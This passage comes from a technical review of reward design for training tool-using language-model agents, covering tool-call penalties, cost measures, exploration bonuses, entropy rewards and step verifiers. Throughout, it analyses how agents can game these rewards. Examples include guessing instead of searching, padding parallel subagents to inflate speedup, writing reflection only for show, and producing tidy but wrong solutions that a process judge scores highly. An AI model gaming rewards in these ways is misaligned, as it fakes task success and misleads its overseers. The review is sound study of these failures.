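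On average, tool calls fell by 24% and performance rose by 37% relative to the best baseline, but results varied widely. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 3.90 calls per question to 0.60, and its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model halved its calls, but its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 69.8%, below the 72.3% it had scored without tools. The training therefore seems to have weakened its mathematical skill, apart from any harm done by skipping useful calls. On vague requests, four of the five models made more calls after training because they needed to ask the user more questions. The drop in calls also carried over to unfamiliar data. On MINTQA, a test of new and obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.03 calls to 1.06 while its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%.

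One limitation is that every model learned from the same fixed set of labeled examples, even though a 7-billion-parameter model may have to look up a fact that a 70-billion-parameter model remembers.

### A reward for the fewest calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, addressed this with reinforcement learning. Their method, OTC-PO, assumes that for each question and each model there is a minimum number of tool calls that produces a correct answer. The minimum can be zero. The total reward is

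$$r = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_\phi,$$

where $r_\phi$ is the ordinary reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), $r_{\text{tool}}$ is an efficiency coefficient between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Multiplying makes this a gated reward. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two terms and found that the model raised its reward by calling fewer tools without answering correctly.

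PPO, as they ran it, has only one attempt per question in each update, so the trainer can't see how few calls would have been enough. The coefficient therefore depends only on the number of calls $m$:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right).$$

The constant $c$ sets how quickly the reward declines. Wang and colleagues set it to the limit on calls, which was 4 in the search experiments. A correct answer then receives 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. The coefficient approaches zero but never reaches it, so a correct answer always receives more than a wrong one.

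With GRPO, the trainer can estimate the minimum from the group of attempts. Let $n$ be the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far. If $n$ is zero, the cosine formula applies. Otherwise the published formula simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m+n}\right).$$

With a minimum of 1, correct answers using 1, 2 and 3 calls get coefficients of 1, 0.87 and 0.71. The coefficient depends on the ratio of $m$ to $n$, so one unnecessary call lowers it by 0.13 when the minimum is 1 but by only about 0.003 when the minimum is 10. The formula also lowers the coefficient for using fewer calls than $n$, but this doesn't affect correct answers, because a correct answer with fewer calls would set a new minimum.

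In the earlier example, the attempts with 2 and 6 searches were correct and those with 1 and 8 were wrong. The fewest searches in a correct attempt is 2, so the rewards are 1, 0.71, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.31, +0.64, −0.97 and −0.97. Training makes both correct attempts more likely, especially the shorter one. But if all four attempts are correct, three with one search and the fourth with three, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if its answer were wrong.

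The gate prevents a wrong answer from outranking a correct one, but the agent can still increase its expected reward by making fewer calls, even when that lowers its chance of success. Under the PPO formula with $c=4$, suppose a model is right 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search. Its expected reward is 0.80 without the search and $0.90 \times 0.87 = 0.78$ with it, so training favours guessing. The first search raises expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by at least 15% in relative terms. The mathematical justification that Wang and colleagues adapt from earlier work doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an ideal policy that gets every question right.

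For GRPO, Wang and colleagues kept the lowest count found over all of training as $n$, so one lucky correct guess made without searching sets $n$ to zero and lowers the reward for every later answer that uses a search. For this reason, Ye and colleagues object to any target that comes from the model's own attempts. They saw a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drift toward making no calls.

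The gate also lets wrong answers earn some reward if $r_\phi$ includes points for correct formatting. A wrong answer in the right format then earns the formatting points times the efficiency coefficient, so it earns more with fewer calls. Wang and colleagues accept this because, in their view, a wrong answer may as well use fewer calls.

### What the savings cost

Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with their own runs of the *Search-R1* method, which rewards only the answer. They trained on Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA, which asks for facts from more than one article. Each cell below gives the Search-R1 result first, then the OTC-PO result. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

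| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0 → 38.3 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1 → 36.6 | 2.11 → 1.01 |
| 3B, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9 → 26.0 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2 → 36.5 | 1.80 → 1.39 |

The 7-billion-parameter PPO model made two-thirds fewer searches on Natural Questions and lost almost no accuracy. Compared with the baseline, it got 6.5% of the questions newly right, which nearly offset the 6.9% it got newly wrong. The 3-billion-parameter PPO model lost nearly five points of accuracy. It had been making fewer than two searches per question, so it probably had fewer unnecessary searches to cut.

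The GRPO models became more accurate while searching less, but some of the gain may come from longer stable training rather than from fewer searches. GRPO training tends to collapse on this task, and Wang and colleagues found that their reward substantially delayed the collapse.

They also changed the prompt for the search experiments, telling the model to make every search count, which may explain part of the drop in calls. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem because they kept the same prompt. In these, the model could call a code interpreter up to three times and was tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.1 to 0.7 on the 2024 problems, with accuracy unchanged at 36.7%. On the 2025 problems, its calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and its accuracy from 26.7% to 23.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model halved its calls, and its accuracy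 fell from 23.3% to 20.0% in both years. Each competition has thirty problems, so each drop in accuracy amounts to one problem.

On five question sets that the models had not trained on, the PPO results again depended on size.

| Test set | 7B: accuracy | Searches | 3B: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.6 → 62.3 | 3.35 → 1.07 | 56.6 → 55.1 | 1.58 → 1.01 |
| PopQA | 42.0 → 42.5 | 3.32 → 1.08 | 42.5 → 40.9 | 1.63 → 1.01 |
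| 2Wiki | 32.6 → 36.3 | 4.12 → 1.87 | 25.8 → 23.5 | 1.68 → 1.05 |
| MuSiQue | 13.5 → 15.2 | 4.29 → 1.94 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 1.92 → 1.05 |
| Bamboogle | 37.5 → 39.1 | 3.64 → 1.83 | 6.3 → 6.3 | 1.77 → 1.02 |

Only the larger model improved, and it did so on all five sets. With GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model improved on every set. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model did worse on 2Wiki, where its average number of searches fell from 2.52 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 34.0% to 31.1%. 2Wiki questions combine several facts, so an average of less than one search looks too low.

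Wang and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a measure they call tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. For the 7-billion-parameter PPO model on Natural Questions, it rose by 215%, from 0.136 to 0.429. But the measure overrates agents that make fewer calls. The 3-billion-parameter PPO model's productivity on the same questions rose by 51% even though its accuracy fell by almost five points. An agent could keep raising its score by cutting calls proportionally faster than it loses correct answers, and the ratio is undefined for an agent that never calls a tool.

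Strengthening the penalty on tool calls by raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 led the 7-billion-parameter PPO model to search more and score lower on Natural Questions. With $\alpha = 2$, it averaged 1.57 searches and scored 35.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a single call then changed the reward too much for the model to learn steadily. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel $\alpha$ altogether.

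### Do cheap tools weaken reasoning?

The paper's title refers to Wang and colleagues' more ambitious claim that a model stops using its own reasoning when tool calls carry no penalty, and that minimising calls develops that reasoning. They call the loss of reasoning cognitive offloading. As evidence, they note that the larger of the two outcome-trained models searched more, although it presumably knew more. They also compare individual trajectories in which the outcome-trained model runs several redundant searches and the OTC-GRPO model answers from memory.

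A simpler explanation could also fit these facts: the extra searches were useless, so the model could drop them and keep its accuracy without reasoning any better. Researchers would have to take the tools away after training and see which model does better to distinguish the two explanations. On the 2025 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without tools solved 6.7%, while the OTC-GRPO model solved 23.3%, so the few remaining calls were apparently still important to its accuracy.

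*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that charging for tool calls can improve accuracy. Its agent decides whether the tables, charts and figures in a paper support or refute a scientific claim. The agent can extract a row or column from a table, convert a chart to text, or zoom in on part of a figure. The reward uses almost the same coefficient as OTC-PO's GRPO version, but takes the minimum only from the current group of attempts. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without this coefficient, keeping the rest of the reward unchanged.

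With the coefficient, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on the other. Calls per example fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and the average response shrank from 2,760 tokens to 1,362. Accuracy most likely rose because some calls had been doing harm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tools misread dense tables and small labels, and a wrong reading can mislead the model more than having none. An outcome reward also discourages harmful calls, as it did for the chart-reading agent in *OpenThinkIMG*, but only through failed attempts, while a charge applies to successful ones too.

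The comparison is biased because Zhou and colleagues tested both versions with a prompt that encouraged tool use, to see whether the coefficient would limit redundant calls. If the extra calls were harmful, that prompt would have hurt the version without the coefficient more, and a neutral prompt might show a smaller gap.

### What to count

Wang and colleagues count calls because this is simple and works for any tool. Other developers count turns, tokens, seconds or dollars, and the choice affects what the agent learns. For the agent that needs the weather in ten cities, suppose each result is 200 tokens long, each tool call takes two seconds, and each round of writing by the model takes three seconds.

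| Measure | All ten queries in one step | One query per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10 | 10 |
| Steps before the answer | 1 | 10 |
| Tool output read by the model | 2,000 tokens | 11,000 tokens |
| Elapsed time | 8 seconds | 53 seconds |

A charge per call treats the two agents as equal, so it gives no reason to send queries together. A charge per step strongly favours the first agent, but it doesn't rise with additional queries within a step, so an agent could send thirty speculative queries at once without a larger penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* counts calls because, if the known solution makes three calls in one step, a budget based on steps would allow only one call and penalise a correct agent for the other two. Its charge also offsets another part of the paper's reward, which gives points for matching the reference calls and would otherwise favour calling as many tools as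 possible.

Sending calls in parallel is usually worth encouraging. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, explains that it reduces the number of turns, the waiting time and the total tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a reward based on how long an attempt takes relative to a reference time, intended to make the model look for work it can do in parallel. MiniMax adds this reward to the performance reward instead of multiplying the two, so a failed attempt can still earn reward for being fast.

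The best strategy under a time limit depends on whether the tools or the model's own writing takes up most of the time. According to *Timely Machine* (2026), an agent with slow tools has time for only a few rounds and should put more thought into each call. If the writing is slower, the agent may do better to reason less and act more often. An agent trained with one set of delays could therefore have the wrong habits for another.

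Time becomes harder to measure when an agent delegates work to subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) counts steps along the critical path: the main agent's own steps plus those of the longest subagent in each parallel group. If the main agent takes 4 steps and its three parallel subagents take 10, 3 and 3, the total is 20 and the critical path is 14. Dividing the total by the critical path gives a speedup of 1.43. Adding a useless fourth subagent that takes 10 steps raises the total to 30 and the speedup to 2.14, but the critical path is still 14, so the user pays for ten more steps and gets the answer no sooner. The study uses these measures only for evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 did reward parallel speedup, but reduced that reward to zero during training so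 that the agent couldn't keep earning it with padded work.

Token counts are closer to the actual cost of running a model, provided they include the right tokens. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, counts everything the agent writes and ignores what its tools return, so printing an entire file adds no more to the count than printing one line. A successful attempt keeps its full reward of 1 up to $N$ tokens. Beyond that, an attempt of $n$ tokens earns $1-\alpha\ln(n/N)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, so each doubling of length lowers the reward by the same amount. Before applying the penalty, the trainer discards any group in which every attempt had the same outcome, so the penalty is never the only training signal.

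The company Cursor combines several measures for its coding model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds up thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool output, the final message, the number of calls and the number of turns, each with its own weight, into one quantity $x$. The penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for illustration, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth costs 0.10. Cursor's reasoning is that users notice a wasted call in a quick edit more than in a job that takes hundreds of calls. It found that the model learned to make several calls in parallel, which fits a penalty that counts turns and tokens as well as calls.

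Money is the natural unit for a penalty when some calls cost far more than others. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to divide work among tools that included web search, a code interpreter and larger language models such as GPT-5. The reward for a solved task depends on its price and elapsed time, compared with other attempts in the batch, and on the user's preferences among tools. Failed attempts receive no reward. Prices vary between training tasks so that the model learns to adjust when they change. A fixed penalty per call would be the same for a question to GPT-5 as for a short Python script. It would even encourage the model to hand the whole task to GPT-5, which an untrained model of the same size already tended to do.

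The trained model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On a test of function calling, it used GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and outperformed an agent that used GPT-5 in every step. These results compare whole systems, so we can't tell from them how much the cost reward contributed.

None of these units distinguishes a productive call from a useless one that incurs the same charge. Ye and colleagues found that calls that returned nothing new were the most common kind of waste in their GAIA trajectories, and the least harmful. Near-exact repeats of earlier calls were rarer and more closely associated with wrong answers, partly because an agent stuck in a loop can use up its limit before it answers. *CARE-PO* therefore charges twice for each repeated call. Wrong answers were also common when a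 result contained a useful clue that the agent never followed up. Charging for calls can't correct that mistake, because the agent needed to make another call.

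## The case for rewarding useful exploration and verification

In a task that takes an agent forty steps, perhaps three of them locate the right file, expose the bug or rule out a false explanation. GRPO with an outcome reward gives all forty steps the same advantage, and a per-step penalty is also the same for each. Supporters of rewarding useful steps want those three to receive more reward than the rest.

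A low step count can come from efficient work or from a guess. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one of four cups hides a red cylinder. Suppose an agent lifts cups 1 and 3, doesn't find the cylinder, and guesses cup 4. It will be right half the time. When it is, a penalty for each step gives it a higher score than an agent that lifted another cup before answering.

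The hard part is finding a measure of usefulness that a program can compute at every step and that an agent can raise only by doing something useful. Researchers looked for one long before language-model agents existed.

### Rewards for novelty

Older reinforcement learning methods usually encouraged exploration by giving the agent a bonus, on top of any task reward, for reaching states it had seldom seen. In the simplest version, the bonus is inversely proportional to the number of visits, so the tenth visit to a state brings a tenth of the first visit's bonus. *RLeXplore* (2024), which traces the idea to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008, reports that such methods are nearly optimal when the number of states is finite but scale poorly to complex environments. An agent that looks at images or web pages may never see exactly the same state twice, so every count stays at one. *Unifying Count-Based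 Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore introduced the pseudo-count, which uses a statistical model to estimate how familiar a state is.

Curiosity methods reward an agent for observations it predicted badly. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that a flaw soon appeared. An agent can never learn to predict a television showing random noise, so it can keep getting reward by watching one. To fix this, Schmidhuber rewarded the decrease in prediction error over time instead of the error itself.

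In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents rewarded only for curiosity learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Mario. But adding a noisy television to a maze slowed learning drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long enough training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking. One fix it proposes is to reward changes in the prediction error, so that the agent loses whatever it gained from turning to the screen when it turns away.

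Novelty is no easier to define for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) discusses a method that gives a bonus for text to which the model assigns low probability, but a model can get this bonus by writing incoherently. *ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, comparing each one with earlier answers to the same question. This bonus can't help with questions that the model always gets wrong, so *ExTra* needs a separate mechanism for those.

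### A penalty for repeated observations

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise repetition instead of rewarding novelty. One of the environments they used was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. ALFWorld responds to any impossible action with the message "Nothing happens." In one logged attempt, an agent trained without the penalty received that message on 31 of its 50 steps and never cooled the mug.

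Their program keeps a list of every observation in the current attempt. If the latest observation $o_{t+1}$ exactly matches one on the list, the step costs $\kappa$. Otherwise it costs nothing:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \kappa\,\mathbb{I}\left[o_{t+1} \in \{o_1,\dots,o_t\}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Dupty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO and set $\kappa$ to 1/40 of the reward for success. The first impossible action in an attempt carries no penalty, because its message is new. Every later one carries a penalty of $\kappa$, even if it is a different action, so the agent learns to avoid impossible actions in general, not just to stop repeating one.

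They chose a penalty because a bonus for new observations could lead the agent to search every cupboard in the house, even when the task didn't require it. Under the penalty, the exploration term is at most zero, so new observations earn nothing. An agent could still avoid the penalty by watching a noisy television, but it would earn no reward for doing so.

The penalty also distinguishes between failed attempts. Around training step 25, only 11% of attempts succeeded. Attempts averaged about 47 steps, and 63% of those steps repeated an observation. The total penalty for these roughly 30 repeats was three-quarters of a success reward. An agent that rarely succeeds could therefore still learn something from most of its failures.

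Dupty and colleagues also prove a result about coverage. If an attempt contains $L$ observations and $D$ of them repeat an earlier one, it contains $U = L - D$ distinct observations, and the total penalty is

$$-\kappa D = -\kappa(L-U).$$

For a fixed $L$, minimizing the penalty is the same as maximizing the number of distinct observations. This no longer holds if the agent can choose when to stop, because it could avoid the penalty by stopping before it repeats an observation. For example, an attempt with 51 observations, 20 of them repeats, covers 31 distinct observations but loses half a success reward, while an attempt that ends after 6 distinct observations loses nothing.

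In ALFWorld, failed attempts run to the 50-step limit, so the agent can shorten an attempt only by succeeding. A research agent that decides when to answer can end an attempt early without succeeding. An agent can do the same in WebShop, the second test environment, which simulates an online shop and ends the attempt when the agent buys something. Dupty and colleagues' WebShop agent shows no sign of having learned to quit early, since its attempts were about as long as a comparison agent's (5.2 steps against 5.5).

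To isolate the effect of the penalty, they trained two ALFWorld agents for 100 steps with the same settings and random seed, one with the penalty and one without. They then tested both on 128 attempts in scenes like those used in training and 128 in unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Familiar scenes: no penalty | Penalty | Unfamiliar scenes: no penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
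| Searching actions that revealed something new | 43.5% | 67.4% | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Different locations visited | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Attempts in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per attempt | 9.9 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

The penalised agent became less repetitive than the other agent before it became more successful. By step 50 of training, it was repeating 51.5% of its observations and the other agent 66.1%, but their success rates were still about equal, at 20.7% and 21.3%. This order is consistent with better exploration causing the later success. It also suggests that repetition didn't fall only because the agent was succeeding more often and so making fewer failed attempts, which are long and repetitive. However, the comparison is based on one run of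 each agent.

After 300 training steps, the penalised agent completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. Dupty and colleagues compare these scores with 54.4% and 51.5% for ordinary PPO, 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO (a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state), and 90.6% and 67.1% for ProxMO, a newer method. They took all the baseline scores from earlier papers and did not rerun the methods for that comparison.

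For further tests they did retrain GiGPO on ALFWorld. It scored 89.1% in familiar scenes and 82.8% in unfamiliar ones, while their agent scored 95.3% and 94.5%, so the advantage over GiGPO looks real. The 40-point gap to ordinary PPO is harder to interpret, because they did not report a full 300-step run of their own PPO set-up without the penalty.

The penalty also needs careful tuning. At 1/10 of the success reward it destabilised training, and at 1/100 it had no effect. Exact matching works in ALFWorld because the simulator builds its messages from fixed templates. On the web, the same useless page might come back with a different advertisement and count as new. In other settings the rule would penalise worthwhile steps. For example, if a coding agent sensibly reruns its tests after an edit and they all pass again, it would be penalised for the duplicate observation.

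### Calls that make the model more certain

Two of the information measures described earlier, those of *IG-Search* and *StepSearch*, need a known answer or a known set of documents. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, use the model's own uncertainty instead. At each token the model has a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the entropy of that distribution is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Li and colleagues average the entropy over the reasoning $r_{k-1}$ before a tool call and the reasoning $r_k$ after it, and take the difference:

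$$\Delta H_k = H(r_k) - H(r_{k-1}).$$

A negative change in entropy means the model was more certain after the call. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o-mini labelled each call as useful or not. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy fell by 0.025 on average after useful calls and rose by 0.019 after useless ones. A Llama model showed the same pattern overall, but on search questions its entropy rose very slightly even after useful calls.

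Their method, TEPO, turns this into a reward in two ways. Both start from the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference, so a completely wrong answer earns nothing. The sparse version multiplies F1 by the share of calls that lowered entropy. A correct answer with four calls, three of which lowered entropy, earns 0.75, while a correct answer with no calls earns the full 1. This works much like a penalty on calls that don't lower entropy. The dense version scores each call separately, giving it $F1 \times (1+\alpha)$ if it lowered entropy and F1 if it didn't. The trainer compares these scores across all calls in the group and applies each one to the reasoning that led to the call.

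| Model and training | Average accuracy on five datasets | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 38.9% | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sparse TEPO | 37.8% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense TEPO | 42.4% | 3.99 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GRPO | 36.4% | 2.02 |
| Llama3.1-8B, sparse TEPO | 36.4% | 1.66 |
| Llama3.1-8B, dense TEPO | 39.0% | 3.60 |

The sparse version makes about 41% fewer tool calls than the baselines. The abstract reports a 72% reduction, but that figure is how many more calls the baselines made than the sparse version. The baselines include models that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with GRPO alone, the reduction is 17% to 18%.

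The dense version supports the argument against low step counts, because it scored highest while making about twice as many calls as GRPO. But the gain comes mostly from mathematics. The Qwen model averaged 50.4% on the three question-answering datasets with both dense TEPO and GRPO, so its whole advantage comes from two AIME competitions of only thirty problems each, although Li and colleagues averaged five evaluation runs. On three harder sets of research questions, a different Qwen model scored 9.9% with dense TEPO and 9.4% with GRPO.

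Training also weakened the signal. On the research questions, useless calls lowered entropy by an average of only 0.003 before reinforcement learning. After sparse training they lowered it by 0.041, so a typical useless call would now pass the test. A reward for certainty can therefore reward a model that has become more certain without learning anything true. The proportion of useful calls rose only from 14.0% to 16.4% with the sparse reward and to 18.5% with the dense one.

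### Step scores from an outside checker

Rewarding verification can mean two things. An outside program or model can check each of the agent's steps and turn the results into rewards, in which case the agent itself doesn't need to check anything. Or the trainer can reward the agent for checking its own work.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, built an outside checker with fixed rules, unlike learned step rewards such as iStar. For question answering, it tests whether the evidence the agent cites matches text in its sources. For code, it replays the agent's own tests on the version they were written for. For mathematics, it checks whether numerical equalities hold. Each check applies to the step that produced the claim, and the scores for one trajectory add up to at most 1. The reward at step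 $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps is

$$r_t = w\,\mathbb{I}[t=T]\,E + (1-w)\,p_t,$$

where $E$ is the outcome reward, $p_t$ is the score from the checks on that step, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Training uses only the outcome for the first 50 updates. After that, the trainer draws a random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

On HotpotQA, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training.

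| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 57.73% |
| Outcome plus step scores from a language-model judge | 58.28% |
| Outcome plus the rule-based checker | 60.18% |
| Outcome plus credit for finding the annotated evidence | 61.40% |
| Credit for finding the annotated evidence, no outcome reward | 47.27% |

The checker helped PPO by about as much, raising accuracy from 55.10% to 57.60%. It beat the language-model judge here without access to the correct evidence, and came close to a reward that used it. On a test of visual mathematics the judge did slightly better (35.2% against 34.5%), probably because the rules can check whether an agent cropped an image as claimed but not whether it interpreted the result correctly.

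The last row suggests that evidence rewards should not replace the outcome reward. Training on evidence alone improved accuracy by only half a point, even with a perfect record of which evidence the agent found. Xu and colleagues also reward passed checks when the final answer is wrong, so whenever $w$ is below 0.5, a wrong answer with a perfect process score earns more than a correct answer with a process score of zero. Despite the paper's title, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents worked over short horizons. The ranking may do little harm on such short tasks, where good evidence usually leads to a good answer.

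A stricter rule is to use step scores only when the outcome carries no information. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies this rule to mathematical reasoning without tools. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong attempts, and scores the steps with a process reward model when every attempt is wrong. Groups with no right attempts are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set, and a pass through the data with GRPO reduced this only to 39.9%.

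Agrawal and colleagues' ablations show how much the gate matters. The figures below are averages over their six mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected variant) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores in place of the outcome | 10.0% |
| The same product, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
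| *VeriGate*'s step scores on every problem, without the outcome | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% |

Without the gate, the step scores rose quickly during training while correctness stayed almost flat. The model had learned to write tidy, numbered solutions that the process reward model liked and that contained basic errors. With the gate, the same kind of score did no such damage. It also added little. *VeriGate* beat GRPO by 3.0 points on average and the better outcome-only variant by 1.2, and for a 7-billion-parameter model the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points. (The improvements of 20% and 12% in the abstract are averages of relative gains, which a few low-scoring tests inflate.)

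*VeriGate* can also favor early steps over equally good later ones because of how it assigns credit. Like the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, it adds up the scores from each step onward, but it subtracts the group average only after summing. If every solution has four steps and every step scores 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first two steps get positive advantages and the last two get negative ones.

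For coding agents, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use a different method to keep rewards for the process from outweighing the outcome. The model being trained compares the debugging behaviour in pairs of its own attempts, using only pairs with the same test result. The resulting bonus is too small to raise a failed attempt above a successful one. Wu and colleagues report consistent improvements on two benchmarks of real software issues, for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Unlike *VeriGate*, their method also applies to groups in which every attempt passes.

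### Rewarding the agent's own checks

An agent that checks its own work can catch errors after training, when no outside checker is available. But an outcome reward gives a right answer the same credit whether or not the agent checked it. *VeriCUA* (2026) addresses this problem for a judge agent, which decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can probe the computer before giving its verdict, but it gets only one attempt at each case, so the trainer can't compare a verdict reached with probing to one reached without it. The reward therefore depends on both whether the judge probed and whether its verdict was right.

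Rewarding every check would teach the agent to check everything. *LocalAgent* (2026) labels training examples as needing verification or not, then rewards tool use on the first kind and restraint on the second. It relabels some of each kind as uncertain so that the agent doesn't learn too rigid a boundary. It also caps the rewards for tool use, because otherwise the agent could collect them while giving wrong answers. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lowers the reward for a search only on questions that the original model could answer without one.

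*MetaResearcher*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaResearcher*, would combine most of the ideas in this dispute in one reward for research agents:

$$R = w_c R_{\text{correct}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_r R_{\text{reflection}} + w_d R_{\text{diversity}},$$

with weights that add up to 1. The efficiency term is 1 up to an expected minimum number of tool calls, then declines, and is 0 beyond a maximum. The reflection term gives points if the agent's reasoning admits that a line of search was unproductive, more points if the agent changes strategy, and more again for the share of page visits that went to distinct sources. The diversity term combines the share of queries that are unique with the share of visits that go to different websites.

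The terms are designed to counter each other, so that the agent is rewarded neither for endless searching nor for giving up. But the reward simply adds them together, without requiring a correct answer before granting the other points. Suppose each weight is 0.25 and the trainer computes efficiency from the number of calls alone. An agent that answers wrongly after one search can collect nearly 0.25 for efficiency and up to 0.25 for diversity, since it has no earlier query to repeat. A correct answer adds only 0.25, so a quick wrong guess could score higher than a correct answer that took a long and somewhat repetitive search. An agent can also easily earn the points for admitting a mistake by writing a sentence, which may encourage reflection that is only for show.

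Yu, Liu and colleagues present a design that no experiment has tested. The figures in their paper, such as halving the number of repeated calls, are targets.

### Rewarding the decision to keep looking

Sin and colleagues reward the more specific behaviour of continuing while the evidence is insufficient and answering once it is sufficient. This also addresses the weakness in the duplicate-observation penalty, since an agent can't do well by stopping early.

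They train the agent in simulated games whose rules are built into the simulator. After each step, the simulator computes the posterior $b$, the probability of each possible answer given everything the agent has observed. In the cups game, after the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, the posterior is one-half for cup 2 and one-half for cup 4. A "teacher" program uses the posterior to look ahead and assigns a probability $\pi^*(u \mid b)$ to each action $u$. The agent's reward for an action is $\log \pi^*(u \mid b)$.

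Lifting another cup at this point earns about 0. Naming cup 4 earns −7.42, even if the cylinder is under cup 4, so a lucky guess gets no credit. One unnecessary step after the evidence is complete reduces the reward only slightly, through the time discount. The trainer samples several actions from the same point in a game and compares them, so the agent learns which was better given the same evidence.

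Sin and colleagues trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on the HiddenGames set of games. They tested the models on new versions of those games and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, the visual puzzles of Pro-Worlds and the simulated kitchen tasks of RoboQuest. Their training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points, while GRPO and PPO with an outcome reward lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points, respectively.

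| Benchmark | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO, outcome only | Posterior reward | Steps: untrained → posterior reward | Premature answers: untrained → posterior reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.6% | 24.9% | 36.2% | 3.3 → 8.3 | 93% → 35% |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.2% | 15.2% | 28.7% | 10.6 → 31.7 | 100% → 90% |
| RoboQuest | 28.4% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 3.1 → 10.0 | 72% → 22% |

The model became more accurate while taking about three times as many steps. A penalty per step would instead have encouraged the early guesses it was already making. Outcome-only GRPO did little to correct those guesses, partly because 19% to 53% of its groups still contained no successful attempt after 50 updates.

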